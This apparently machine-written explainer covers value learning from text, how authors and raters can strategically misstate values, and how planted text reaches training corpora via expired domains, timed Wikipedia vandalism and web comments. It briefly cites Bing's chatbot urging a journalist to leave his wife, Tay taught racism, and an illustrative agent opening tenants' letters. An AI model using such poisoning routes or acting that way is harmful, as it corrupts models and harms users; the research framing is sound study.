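# Strategic and machine-generated writing in the record from which AI learns human values

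## How machines learn human values from writing

Value learning is the inference of what people want or approve of from evidence such as their actions, ratings and writing. The field arose because engineers have usually built machines to pursue an objective written in advance, and nobody can write down everything that people care about. A machine that could infer human values from evidence would not need a complete list. Writing provides a great deal of this evidence, from novels and court judgments to restaurant reviews and arguments on internet forums. Below, "the learner" means the machine or training process that infers human values from text, and "the written record" means all the text available to it.

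The written record can teach an AI human values only to the extent that what people write reflects what they value. That connection weakens when people write to influence the AI, and it weakens further when machines produce much of the text.

### Russell's third principle

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, gave value learning its best-known statement. He starts with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. A capable machine with a slightly wrong objective would fail people in the same way. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) therefore proposed three principles for a different kind of machine. Its only objective is to realise human preferences, and it is initially uncertain what they are. The third principle, as restated in his essay *Artificial Intelligence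 and the Problem of Control*, is that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour."

Russell uses "preference" to mean anything a person would like their life to contain, however trivial, and not only a view on moral dilemmas. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines behaviour broadly to include choices, inaction, commands, requests, permissions, artifacts and social structures. Writing is itself behaviour, and it often reports what other people did.

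Russell's optimism rests on the second of these. In a TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) remarked that most writing is about "human beings doing things and other people getting upset about it". A novel or a newspaper shows that people break promises and also that others mind, which a bare log of actions would leave out. In an essay for Edge, an online magazine, he compared this with customary international law, which rests on what states habitually do when they act from a sense of obligation. In *Human Compatible* he points to duller records, Sumerian and Egyptian accounts of copper traded for barley, from which a reader can still learn something about how people weighed one good against another.

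In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell said that books and novels hold "a wealth of information from which machines could build a general prior", a starting estimate of what people in general want. He does not expect books to reveal what any particular person wants, so the machine would refine the estimate for an individual as it learned, for example, that she is a vegan.

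Russell also told the TED audience that books are heavily biased because they dwell on kings, princes and elite white men. *Human Compatible* adds propaganda, fiction and politicians' pronouncements to the list of difficulties, and offers a general remedy, which is for machines to treat communications "as moves in a game rather than as statements of fact". This is sound but incomplete, because a machine can't interpret a text that way without knowing the author's aims and circumstances.

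### The inference as Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows where that knowledge enters:

P(values | text) ∝ P(text | values) × P(values)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results are divided by their total at the end to make the probabilities add up to one. In an example with invented figures, a café regular called Ana posts a review praising the quiet, and the learner has to judge whether she cares a great deal about quiet.

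The last term, P(values), is the prior, the learner's estimate before reading the review. If three in ten customers care a great deal about quiet, the prior probability that Ana does is 30 per cent. The middle term, P(text | values), is the likelihood, the probability that a person with given values would post such a review. Suppose it is 40 per cent for customers who care about quiet and 5 per cent for everyone else. The term on the left is the posterior, the estimate after reading. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior gives 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 if Ana cares about quiet and 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 if she doesn't. Dividing 0.12 by the sum of the two gives a posterior probability of 77 per cent that she cares about quiet.

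The whole change in the estimate comes from the middle term. Quiet-lovers are eight times as likely as other people to write such a review. If the two groups were equally likely to write it, the estimate would stay at 30 per cent.

The learner never observes the middle term, however. It has to assume a model of how people come to write what they write. For choices in general, the usual assumption is a formula that researchers call Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out as

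P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

Here c is a choice, E[U(c)] is how much the person expects to value its result, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 choices are random, and as β approaches infinity the person becomes certain to pick the best option. The formula allows for random mistakes but not systematic errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list many ways in which people depart from it, including loss aversion and framing effects.

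A machine with a wrong model of how a person acts will infer the wrong values. In Russell's example, a chess player blunders and loses, and a machine that assumed perfect play would conclude that the player wanted to lose. More data does not necessarily fix this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations cannot rule out some absurd ones, such as the hypothesis that people act to frustrate their own preferences. The same behaviour can fit different combinations of values and models of the person, so the learner needs some assumption of its own to separate the two.

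Experiments on learning from language make the assumption explicit. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), a teacher knows the goal of a task and sends messages to a learner that does not. The learner extracts from each message its sentiment and the features of the task it refers to, then updates an estimate of how much the teacher cares about each feature. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) has a richer model of the speaker, a weighted mixture of two purposes:

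P(utterance | preferences, situation) = α × P_action + (1 − α) × P_reward

The first part covers words chosen to get the listener to do the right thing now, and the second covers words that describe what the speaker wants in general. The weight α sets the balance between them. In both designs the speaker is a person who addresses the machine and wants it to understand.

Most of the written record fits neither design. The scribe who noted the copper and the barley was not teaching a machine. When a learner treats such a document as evidence, its middle term contains a different assumption, that a human wrote the text for human readers or for nobody, without considering what a machine would conclude. The author may have been lying to a tax collector, but a careful learner can allow for that as a historian does, because such motives are old and leave other traces. The assumption excludes an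 author whose choice of words depends on the learner.

### Two ways the assumption fails

The first failure occurs when an author has a motive to mislead. Suppose the café chain installs software that reads reviews and sets the volume of the music. Customers who mildly prefer quiet now have a reason to write as though they can't bear noise, so their reviews resemble those of people who really can't, and the middle term flattens. Or the owner may post the review under Ana's name, in which case her tastes have no bearing on the wording. If the learner assigns a 50 per cent chance that the owner wrote it, and the owner would praise the quiet 40 per cent of the time whatever Ana thinks, the posterior falls from 77 per cent to 43 per cent. A learner that doesn't account for this possibility stays at 77 per cent, which is worse, because it is as confident as before even though the review is now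 weaker evidence.

People without hostile motives may still exaggerate to teach a machine to serve them well, as a parent does with a small child. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which assumption is safer when a machine cannot tell whether people are acting naturally or teaching. They proved that the literal reading, which treats behaviour as natural, is more robust to being wrong, and their experiments with human data agreed. Their theorem covers games in which the person and the machine share a single payoff. It does not apply when an author wants something the machine's other users do not, a conflict that appears as soon as one machine serves several people.

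The second failure occurs when a text has no human author. If a program generates a thousand café reviews, a review that praises the quiet doesn't do so because a customer liked it. The wording comes from reviews that people wrote earlier and from whatever instructions the program's operator gave. The text still contains some information about people, but most of it is second-hand. A learner that treats each generated review as new evidence counts the same earlier reviews repeatedly.

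### How language models take in values

Developers train current chatbots in stages, and the chatbots learn values at each stage. They do not learn them by applying Bayes' rule to a library.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. Developers assemble a corpus, the part of the written record that they collect and filter for a particular model. Much of the raw text comes from the web, often through Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies web pages in bulk and publishes the copies for free. In a statement to a US Senate hearing, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI*, one developer listed its sources as publicly available content, licensed content and content written by human reviewers. The model then practises a single task, predicting the word that comes next in a stretch of text. After each attempt, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine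 its output, to make the correct word slightly more probable. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, described the ChatGPT of that time as a circuit of 175 billion parameters trained on several hundred billion words.

Nothing in the task mentions values, yet good prediction requires a grasp of them. To continue a story in which a nurse finds a wallet full of cash and keeps it, a model has to register how the other characters are likely to react. An ideal predictor can be described in the terms used above:

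P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(next word | author, text so far) × P(author | text so far)

The sum runs over the kinds of author who might have written the passage. An ideal predictor infers from the opening lines whether the author is a priest or a salesman, and continues accordingly. Real models only approximate this, but the formula still explains why pretraining teaches a model to write like many authors, each with their own values, rather than giving it a single set of values.

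Russell argues that because people write to persuade, to sell, to win office or to win a spouse, a model that imitates their words may pick up the corresponding goals as modes that a conversation can switch on. In his testimony, he gives the example of an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which declared its love for a *New York Times* journalist and urged him to leave his wife. He notes that the same model might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. In his opening statement at the hearing, *AI Regulation* (2023), he said that such models "learn to imitate humans and probably absorb all-too-human goals". One strange conversation is weak evidence that models absorb goals, and it is much less doubtful that they reproduce the persuasive styles in their training text.

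Post-training then uses far less text, chosen far more carefully, to make the model behave as an assistant. In the process Russell described in 2023, pairs of paid workers first wrote many thousands of conversations, with one playing the user and the other a polite and helpful machine, and the model learned to imitate the machine's part. Then thousands of people ranked alternative answers for accuracy, politeness and the avoidance of improper topics. The developer used these rankings to train a measure of quality, then trained the model further to give answers that scored well on it. Slides from the 2025 NeurIPS conference on machine learning describe the same loop, in which a reward model scores each output and an algorithm uses the score to update the chatbot. Many developers now also have models rate answers against written principles, which replaces some of the evidence from people with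 the developer's own statement of what is right.

The two stages thus draw on different people. The developer pays and instructs the raters, who know that they are teaching a machine. The corpus has far more writers, most of whom did not know that they were teaching one.

### Describing values and acting on them

A machine can know what people value without coming to value it itself. Russell uses this distinction to answer critics who say that a machine trained on human conduct would learn to misbehave. He writes in *Human Compatible* that criminologists do not become criminals. A machine that watches an official take bribes to pay his children's school fees should learn that he cares about their education, and should look for an honest way to help. In the Edge essay, a robot that watches its owner make coffee learns that the owner wants coffee, but does not come to want any itself.

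The answer works for the machine Russell proposes because its objective of serving people is separate from its estimate of what they want. Language models don't have this separation. The same parameters hold the knowledge of how people who take bribes talk and the tendency to talk like them, and pretraining rewards convincing imitation as readily as accurate analysis. Post-training favours some ways of talking over others, but Russell observes that it made harmful answers rarer without eliminating them. A model's score on a test of what people want is therefore weak evidence of how it will act. For example, a model may correctly state that most tenants would object to a landlord reading their post, then open the tenants' letters when acting as an agent managing a landlord's affairs.

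Corrupted text can therefore do two kinds of damage. It can give a well-disposed model false beliefs about what people want, or it can change what the model is disposed to do without changing those beliefs.

### Retrieval

Many chatbots also look up web pages while answering a question, a technique called retrieval. The system runs a search and copies passages from the results into the model's input alongside the user's question. The model can then draw on those passages in its answer. A page from a lobby group can strongly influence the answer, especially when the search finds little else on the subject. But retrieval does not change the model's parameters, so the page has no influence on the next user's answer unless the search returns it again.

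By contrast, a single page in a training corpus usually has a tiny effect on the model's parameters, but that effect remains after the page disappears from the web and can show in conversations unrelated to the page's subject. A page can influence chatbots through both retrieval and training, since one that a chatbot retrieves today may also enter the corpus of a later model. When someone shows that a planted page changed a chatbot's answer, the first question is whether the chatbot looked the page up or learned from it in training.

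## Why authors have reason to misstate their values to a learning machine

A person who is a machine's only teacher and only user has no reason to mislead it about what they want. If a woman whose robot cooks for her alone tells it she loves mushrooms when she hates them, it will serve her food she dislikes. Researchers model this arrangement as an assistance game, in which a robot and a human share one payoff and only the human knows at the start what it is. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that the human in such a game has an incentive to teach the robot her preferences as well as she can.

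A person's incentive to be truthful changes when a robot cooks for her household rather than for her alone. If she falsely claims that mushrooms make her ill, she alters what everybody eats and gets a menu closer to her own taste at the others' expense. Fickinger and colleagues call this a multi-principal assistance game, where a principal is a person on whose behalf the robot acts. The robot tries to maximise some combination of everyone's payoffs, such as the sum, while each person tries to maximise their own. Lying can benefit a person because these aims differ. This can happen without malice whenever people disagree and one machine has to serve them all.

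A language model serves far more people than a household robot does, and it learns from anyone whose writing enters the training corpus. Strategic authorship means choosing what to write for its effect on the learner.

### Ten authors and one number

Suppose ten people each write one text about how much weight, from 0 to 1, a machine should give to privacy when it conflicts with convenience. Nine believe the answer is 0.4 and the tenth believes it is 0.7. The learner averages the weights they state. If everyone is honest, it gets (9 × 0.4 + 0.7) / 10 = 0.43.

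The tenth author wants the machine to use 0.7, so he writes 1.0 instead, which raises the average to 0.46. To reach 0.7 with a single text he would have to write 10 × 0.7 − 9 × 0.4 = 3.4, which the scale does not allow. But he can post nine texts at 1.0 under nine names. The learner then counts eighteen authors and gets (3.6 + 9) / 18 = 0.70.

The other nine may anticipate the exaggeration. If the tenth author posts one text at 1.0 and each of the nine writes 0.33, the average returns to 0.4. Nobody then gains by changing their text, because the nine have the result they want and the tenth is already at the top of the scale. The learner's average is one that most of them accept, but all ten texts are false, and anyone who later uses them to find out what people believe will be misled. Online ratings give people the same incentive. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*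 (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes a reviewer who thinks a product deserves a 7 but gives it a 10 because the earlier ratings average 6.

A learner can make the exaggeration useless by taking the median, the middle value when the reports are sorted. If nine authors report 0.4, the median is 0.4 whatever the tenth reports. The median is strategyproof here, meaning that no participant gains by misstating their preferences, whatever the others do. *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money* (Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo, 2011) restates a general version that the economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980. It applies when the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Suppose a rule must be strategyproof, treat everybody alike and never pick an outcome when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. The rule must then take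 the median of the reports and some fixed values that the designer adds beforehand.

Moulin's theorem assumes that each person reports once. If the tenth author posts ten texts at 0.7, the median of the learner's nineteen reports is 0.7, and he gets the result he wants without exaggerating. Todo and colleagues give a smaller example. Three people stand at 1, 2 and 3, and the one at 1 reports three times, which moves the median from 2 to 1. They also work out which rules withstand repeated reporting. The designer must fix a default value in advance. The rule returns the default if it lies between the lowest and highest reports, and otherwise returns the report closest to it.

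With a default of 0.5, the ten authors get 0.5 no matter how many extra texts they write at 0.7. But they would also get 0.5 if nine thousand people wrote 0.4 and one person wrote 0.7. In *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures*, Todo, Okada and Yokoo (2019) report a theorem that extends the point from a line to options arranged in a network. If an efficient rule resists false names, then some rule that ignores how many reports back each position serves every participant just as well. A learner protected in this way loses much of what it was meant to learn from people's writing, because it ignores how many people hold each view.

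### Gibbard's theorem

Many questions of value have options that can't be ordered along a line. A machine may have to choose among several ways to answer a grieving user, and people may rank them in any order. The central result for such cases is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) states it for voting rules that involve no chance, with at least three options and no restriction on preferences. No such rule can be strategyproof, allow every option to win and take more than one person's preferences into account. The typical lie is familiar from elections, where a voter whose favourite has no chance of winning claims to like her second choice best in order to keep out a candidate she detests.

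The problem disappears when there are only two options, since nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. The philosopher Allan Gibbard later extended the theorem to rules that use chance. He showed that the strategyproof ones are lotteries over rules that either restrict the outcome to two options fixed in advance or let a single person choose.

The theorem shows that, for some combination of preferences, someone can gain by lying. It does not show how often such combinations arise, and a liar usually needs some idea of what other people will report. In the ten-author example a rough idea is enough, because anyone who knows that most people are below him knows to exaggerate upward.

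Fickinger and colleagues applied Gibbard's results to machines that learn by watching people. Each person demonstrates what they want by acting, the robot infers everyone's preferences, and it then acts for the group. A person h cares about both stages:

U_h = α × (value to h of h's own demonstration) + (1 − α) × (value to h of what the robot then does)

The weight α runs from 0 to 1. Someone who demonstrates her taste by cooking and eating a month of dinners has a high α, because a false demonstration would mean a month of bad meals, while someone who fills in a questionnaire has an α close to 0. The weight rises with the number of demonstrations a person gives and falls with the number of times the robot will act afterwards.

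When α is small enough, the demonstration is in effect a vote, and Gibbard's theorem applies. If the robot's method involves no chance, a person's best strategy can depend on what the others do, unless one person dictates the outcome or the robot limits itself to two possible courses of action.

The researchers then looked for a way to gain by lying to a standard algorithm. Two simulated people each traced a path through a five-by-six grid of squares with three features that a person might like. The algorithm pooled the two paths and searched for rewards under which a good path would meet each feature as often, on average, as the pooled paths did. Because the algorithm averages, the best lie follows the same arithmetic as the impossible 3.4 above: for each feature, the liar aims for twice the count on her ideal path minus the count on her partner's path.

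The second person liked the first two features and was indifferent to the third. She did best by being honest when her partner cared only about the first feature, but by taking a dishonest path when her partner cared only about the third. In a follow-up later the same year, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) proved that a computer can find the best dishonest path in polynomial time, so the difficulty of the calculation does little to prevent such lying. However, the liar in their model knows exactly what the other person demonstrated, which an author on the web never does.

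### Making a lie expensive

The formula also suggests raising α as a remedy. In another model from the first paper, people take turns choosing among several actions whose rewards they know, and each collects the reward from her own choices. The robot sees the choices but not the rewards, and picks one action for everybody at the end. A person who lies during her turns gives up reward each time.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman's favourite action is worth 0.5 to her and her next favourite 0.3. If she has 25 turns and picks something other than her favourite in a tenth of them, she loses at least 25 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5. She can gain at most 0.5 from the robot's final choice, so with more than 25 turns, any strategy that picks her favourite less than 90 per cent of the time is worse for her than honesty. Fickinger and colleagues proved the general version, in which more turns leave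 less scope to gain by lying. But their robot acts only once. If it acted a thousand times, she could gain a thousand times as much from its behaviour, and the same guarantee would require 25,000 turns.

The follow-up paper calls a mechanism collegial when people obtain enough of their rewards through their own work. It weights the direct consequences of a demonstration by β relative to those of the robot's behaviour (this β is unrelated to the one in Boltzmann rationality). If rewards are whole numbers no greater than M, then β > M is enough to make any mechanism safe from manipulation. With a single action, this is because a person who lies loses at least β in reward, and the robot's behaviour can make up for at most M. When rewards can take any value, the condition becomes β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best and next-best reward. If somebody is almost indifferent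 between their two best actions, γ is tiny, so the required weight is very large.

Even a smaller weight on direct consequences reduces the incentive to act strategically. Fickinger and colleagues calculated that, in a vote among three people over three options, one third of possible preferences give a voter reason to act strategically when the vote has no direct consequences. The share falls to one ninth when the direct consequences count as much as the outcome. In the grid, however, the liar became honest only when β exceeded about 100.

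Their real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from the people who talked to it. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks, using both of the tenth author's methods, extreme content and extreme numbers of messages. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had read people's work accounts instead of anonymous ones, because writing abuse under one's own name at work has consequences. They offer this as a remedy for extreme content but not for the number of messages.

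### Most writing is cheap

A person who writes that privacy should outweigh convenience gives up no convenience by writing it, but a model that learns from the text may act on it millions of times. Most opinion on the web therefore seems to have an α close to zero, so Gibbard's theorem would apply to it. The Sumerian copper trader, by contrast, gave up his barley whether or not anyone later read the tablet.

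Writing for human readers has consequences. A reviewer who praises a dreadful café misleads her friends, and they may hold it against her. These consequences matter least when an author expects no person to read the page.

Even when α is very small, most authors won't lie, because the gain from a lie also depends on how far one text moves the learner. The tenth author's exaggeration raised an average of ten reports by 0.03. Among ten million reports, it would raise the average by 0.00000003, and a mild distaste for lying would outweigh that. Strategic authors should therefore mostly be those who have a lot at stake, can publish in volume or write on subjects that few others cover. Governments and companies that run paid campaigns often meet all three conditions.

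Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out a theory showing that such messages can still carry information. In their best-known example, a sender knows a number that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A receiver hears the sender's message and chooses an action. The receiver wants the action to match the number, while the sender wants it to be higher than the number by a fixed amount b, and both of them know this.

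If b is 0, the sender can report the truth, as the owner of the cooking robot does. If b is 0.1, a receiver who believed exact figures would hear every figure inflated by 0.1, and if he subtracted 0.1, the sender would inflate by more. Exact reports therefore fail, but the sender can still credibly say "low" for numbers below 0.3 and "high" for the rest. The receiver responds with the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender whose number is exactly 0.3 would like an action of 0.4, halfway between the two responses, so she has no reason to prefer either word. Once b reaches 0.25, no message carries any information.

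The theory thus predicts that writing that takes little effort will be vaguer evidence than it looks, and worthless only where interests diverge widely. But it understates the problem for language models. Crawford and Sobel's receiver knows the sender's bias and allows for it, so he ends up less informed but not deceived. Pretraining has no step that corrects for an author's bias. A model may learn to recognise advertising or propaganda as genres, but only when the text shows signs of them.

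### Writing that costs something

If people are more honest when they have to give something up to back a claim, writing that requires this should be better evidence of their values, and some of it is. A tenant who signs a lease at a higher rent for a quiet flat has backed her claim to like quiet with money. But leases understate how much quiet matters to people who can't afford the higher rent. Fickinger and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about voting schemes in which people pay to express stronger preferences, since willingness to pay reflects wealth as well as desire.

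A witness who lies under oath about facts can go to prison, but no court punishes her for overstating how much the noise next door upset her. Sworn testimony is therefore good evidence of what people did to each other and much weaker evidence of how much they minded.

Writing under one's own name is the case closest to the remedy for Tay, and it shows a limit of that remedy. The collegial mechanism works because people in the model do best by demonstrating what they really want, but an employee writing from a work account does best by writing what the employer tolerates. Tay would have learned workplace norms from such writing, which are better than racist jokes but may be no closer to what the writers privately valued. Social penalties often depend on whether a statement is unpopular, and heavier penalties then make people conform.

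Spending more on an advertising campaign does not make it more sincere. The economist Michael Spence explained why in his 1973 work on job-market signals, which showed that a signal's cost separates honest senders from dishonest ones only if it is higher for the dishonest. A lobby group pays the same for a true article as for a false one. Its spending shows that it wants something, which could be useful to a learner, but the article may still be misleading.

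A learner that relied only on actions that require a sacrifice would also miss some compromises that people would accept. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but each person, acting for themselves, will choose the option they value at 0.6. Fickinger and colleagues use this case to show that even honest demonstrations can hide the best compromise. People can write that they could live with the middle option, which their choices would seldom reveal.

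Charging for each extra text differs from penalizing lies. Wagman and Conitzer studied votes between two options in which a person's first vote is free and each further vote costs c, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to that person. Their rule sets the leading option's chance of winning at 1/2 + c × (its lead in votes), capped at 1, except that an option with all the votes always wins. An extra vote then raises an option's chance of winning by at most c, which is what the vote costs, so nobody profits from voting twice. As the number of voters grows, close contests become rare and the rule almost always picks the majority's choice.

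The protection weakens when people share the expense. Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule that withstands such coalitions. When the expense, c, is 0.1 of the stake and support for one option is anywhere between one third and two thirds, that rule goes against the majority at least 40 per cent of the time in very large groups. c is lowest for those with the most to gain, because their stake is largest, and cheap machine-written text lowers it for everyone.

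### Ratings, where the developer controls more

Post-training gives developers advantages they lack with the written record. The developer picks the raters, decides what they compare and can pay them for honesty. But *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice (2026)* describes raters who understand how the developer combines their answers as strategic agents. It cites work by Siththaranjan and colleagues, who found that ordinary training on pooled comparisons implicitly applies the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others each voter ranks below it. Under that rule, a rater can help her favourite by ranking its strongest rival last, even if she thinks the rival is quite good.

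*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-rater example that shows how easily a rater can gain by misstating her values. In a concrete version, answers vary in brevity and warmth, the first rater values only brevity, and the second values only warmth. Answer A scores 1/2 on both qualities, and answer B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, the system chooses A, which has a total value of 1 against 3/4 for B. The first rater then pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity. Her apparent value for A falls to 0, the apparent totals become 1/2 for A and 3/4 for B, and the system chooses B. She gains 1/4, and the second rater's value falls from 1/2 to 0.

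A single strategic rater can do far worse damage. The same paper constructs a case in which all the raters but one care about one quality, the remaining rater cares slightly about another, and nobody cares about a third. The remaining rater claims to care intensely about the third quality, which is abundant in the answer she slightly prefers. Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that maximises the sum of reported values, then picks that answer, and total welfare drops from nearly the maximum to nearly zero. More ratings don't help, because the system has already estimated her false report perfectly. The researchers designed this case as a worst case, and it does not measure what raters do.

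Requiring complete strategyproofness can also greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters can produce 1/k of the best achievable welfare or less. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which leaves only dictatorships and choices between two fixed options. Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite, worthless to the other nine, and all ten share a second choice that they like almost as much. A dictator picks his own favourite, which makes only him happy, although the shared second choice would have made all ten nearly as happy.

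Their alternative leaves raters a small incentive to lie. The algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, uses each rater's comparisons to estimate how much that rater cares about each quality, with a margin of error. For every combination of values within those margins, it takes the median across raters for each quality separately. It then chooses the behaviour whose worst result under any of these medians is best. The median blocks exaggeration, as it did with the ten authors.

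The most that a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of qualities and n is the number of comparisons per rater, multiplied by a factor that is large when her comparisons leave some possible behaviours untested. The gap between the welfare achieved and the best achievable also shrinks to zero as the number of raters grows, provided that the number of comparisons per rater grows fast enough.

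Developers can also use payments to encourage truthful answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics (2026)* points to older schemes, such as the Bayesian truth serum, that pay people in ways that draw out truthful opinions when nobody can check the answers directly. According to *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing (2026)*, however, payment schemes for model training have mostly covered a single round. Workers who return repeatedly have more room to misreport to gain long-term influence. Payments also cannot change how truthful people were when they wrote the existing record.

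### Why the median fails on anonymous text

The guarantees for the pessimistic median rest on several assumptions, and anonymous web text violates the most important ones. The algorithm needs to know which person gave each rating, but on the web one person can write as ten authors. If all ten give a rating of 0.7, the median no longer limits that person's influence.

The algorithm also assumes that the developer fixes in advance what each rater will compare, so a rater can't affect how thoroughly her data test the possible behaviours. Web authors, however, choose their own subjects, and so decide where the evidence is plentiful. For example, a company can write at length about the one regulation it dislikes and nothing about the rest.

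Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the raters represent the population whose preferences matter. People who publish are not a representative sample of that population, and those who publish to influence a machine are even less representative. The researchers also assume that each person's values are a weighted sum of known qualities, and that the machine can adjust every quality independently. Both assumptions are doubtful even for ratings. The machine may not be able to make an answer both very short and very thorough, for example.

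The ideal predictor in the previous section continues a passage as each of its possible authors would, in proportion to their probability, so pretraining takes neither an average nor a median. This resembles a rule that economists call random dictatorship, in which a lottery picks one person to decide. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, found a similar structure in training on pooled ratings. If people's values are weighted sums of known features, the trained model has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as a system that draws a rater at random for each question and follows that rater's choice.

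They proved that this is strategyproof when raters always pick the answer they prefer. A rater can only choose a side, so she cannot exaggerate, and lying gives her share of the decisions to the other side. But real raters are not always consistent, and one who would honestly choose an answer 60 per cent of the time gains by exaggerating and choosing it every time.

With the ten authors, an ideal predictor gives 0.4 in nine answers out of ten and 0.7 in the tenth. The tenth author now has no reason to write 1.0, because the answers that reflect his text would change from 0.7 to 1.0, and he prefers 0.7. But he does have reason to write more. If he writes ten texts at 0.7, he accounts for ten of the nineteen texts and about 53 per cent of the answers. Conitzer and Yokoo make the same objection to random dictatorship in online votes, where a person with extra identities has extra chances of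 being drawn. The proof by Wojtowicz and colleagues requires that a person's weight not depend on what they report, but in an unfiltered corpus authors increase their own weight by publishing more.

Post-training usually moves a model from this spread of answers towards one answer for everybody. If that answer is a compromise between the views in the text, authors can again benefit from exaggerating their views. Publishing many copies benefits them in either case, unless the developer removes the copies or counts them as one.

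## How planted text reaches a training set

A strategic author's text can affect a model's training only if it enters the corpus, and most web pages never do. Data poisoning means placing text in training data to change what the trained model does. Much of the early research assumed that attackers could place the text and measured the damage. But whether the text gets in depends mostly on website owners, web crawler operators and model developers, rather than on its author.

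### From web page to corpus

Few developers publish how they assemble a training corpus. The Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on the open model of the same name, gives the number of documents at each stage of assembly.

A crawler fetches a page, if the site's owner allows it. An extractor then strips out menus and code and keeps what looks like the main text. Filters drop pages that are too short, too repetitive or not in English. The developer removes duplicates, scores the remaining pages for quality and decides how much text to use on each topic.

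| Stage | Who controls it | Web documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling and extraction | Site owner, crawl operator, developer | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based and language filters | Developer | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | Developer | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near copies and repeated passages | Developer | 9.7 billion |
| Selection of the final mix | Developer | 3.15 billion |

About one document in eighty reached the final mix. The developers removed exact copies, which made up two thirds of what had passed the filters, so an author who posts the same page at a thousand addresses gains little. Short passages repeated inside otherwise different pages are harder to catch, because the developers removed a repeated passage only if it was at least 500 bytes long, roughly 80 words. They also used the text they rated highest up to seven times, so a planted passage on a well-rated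 page could count more than once.

### Lapsed domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two ways an outsider could be sure of getting material into a dataset. Both exploit a delay between one person checking the content and another copying it.

The first concerned image datasets, many of which, for reasons of cost and copyright, are only lists of web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, which anyone can buy. The researchers calculated that $60 would buy control of 0.01 per cent of the images in either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each. They bought some domains, served no images from them, and in six months logged more than 800 downloads that they could have tampered with. They looked for signs that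 anyone had already done this and found none.

The second concerned Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which preserve any vandalism present when an article is copied. Snapshots of the English edition began on the 1st and 20th of each month. The copying program took nearly a day and visited articles in a fixed order, so the researchers could usually predict when it would reach an article to within about half an hour. Using these predictions and 18 months of records on how quickly editors revert bad edits, they estimated that a vandal could have got changes into the snapshot for 6.5 per cent of English articles. The median estimate for other languages was 8.2 per cent. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real vandal well below these figures.

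Wikipedia could defend itself by visiting articles in random order, or by holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. Carlini and colleagues point out that neither remedy would work for Common Crawl, where nobody reviews changes and there is no agreed correct version of a page. Common Crawl is also far larger, supplying 76 per cent of the tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) in the final Olmo 3 mix, compared with 0.04 per cent from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks.

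### Comments on other people's pages

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked for a route into this larger part of the corpus. Many websites let strangers add text to their pages through comment sections. The researchers' method, which they call HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that a comment reaches the corpus as a product of three factors:

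P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Each factor is the chance of passing one stage for text that has passed the stages before it.

The researchers examined 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl and found comment systems on 3.4 per cent of them. Without posting anything on real websites, they replaced existing comments in stored copies of such pages with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the extractor and filters used for Olmo 3. Extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of the pages that still had one passed the filters. Multiplying these three rates (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives about 0.13 per cent.

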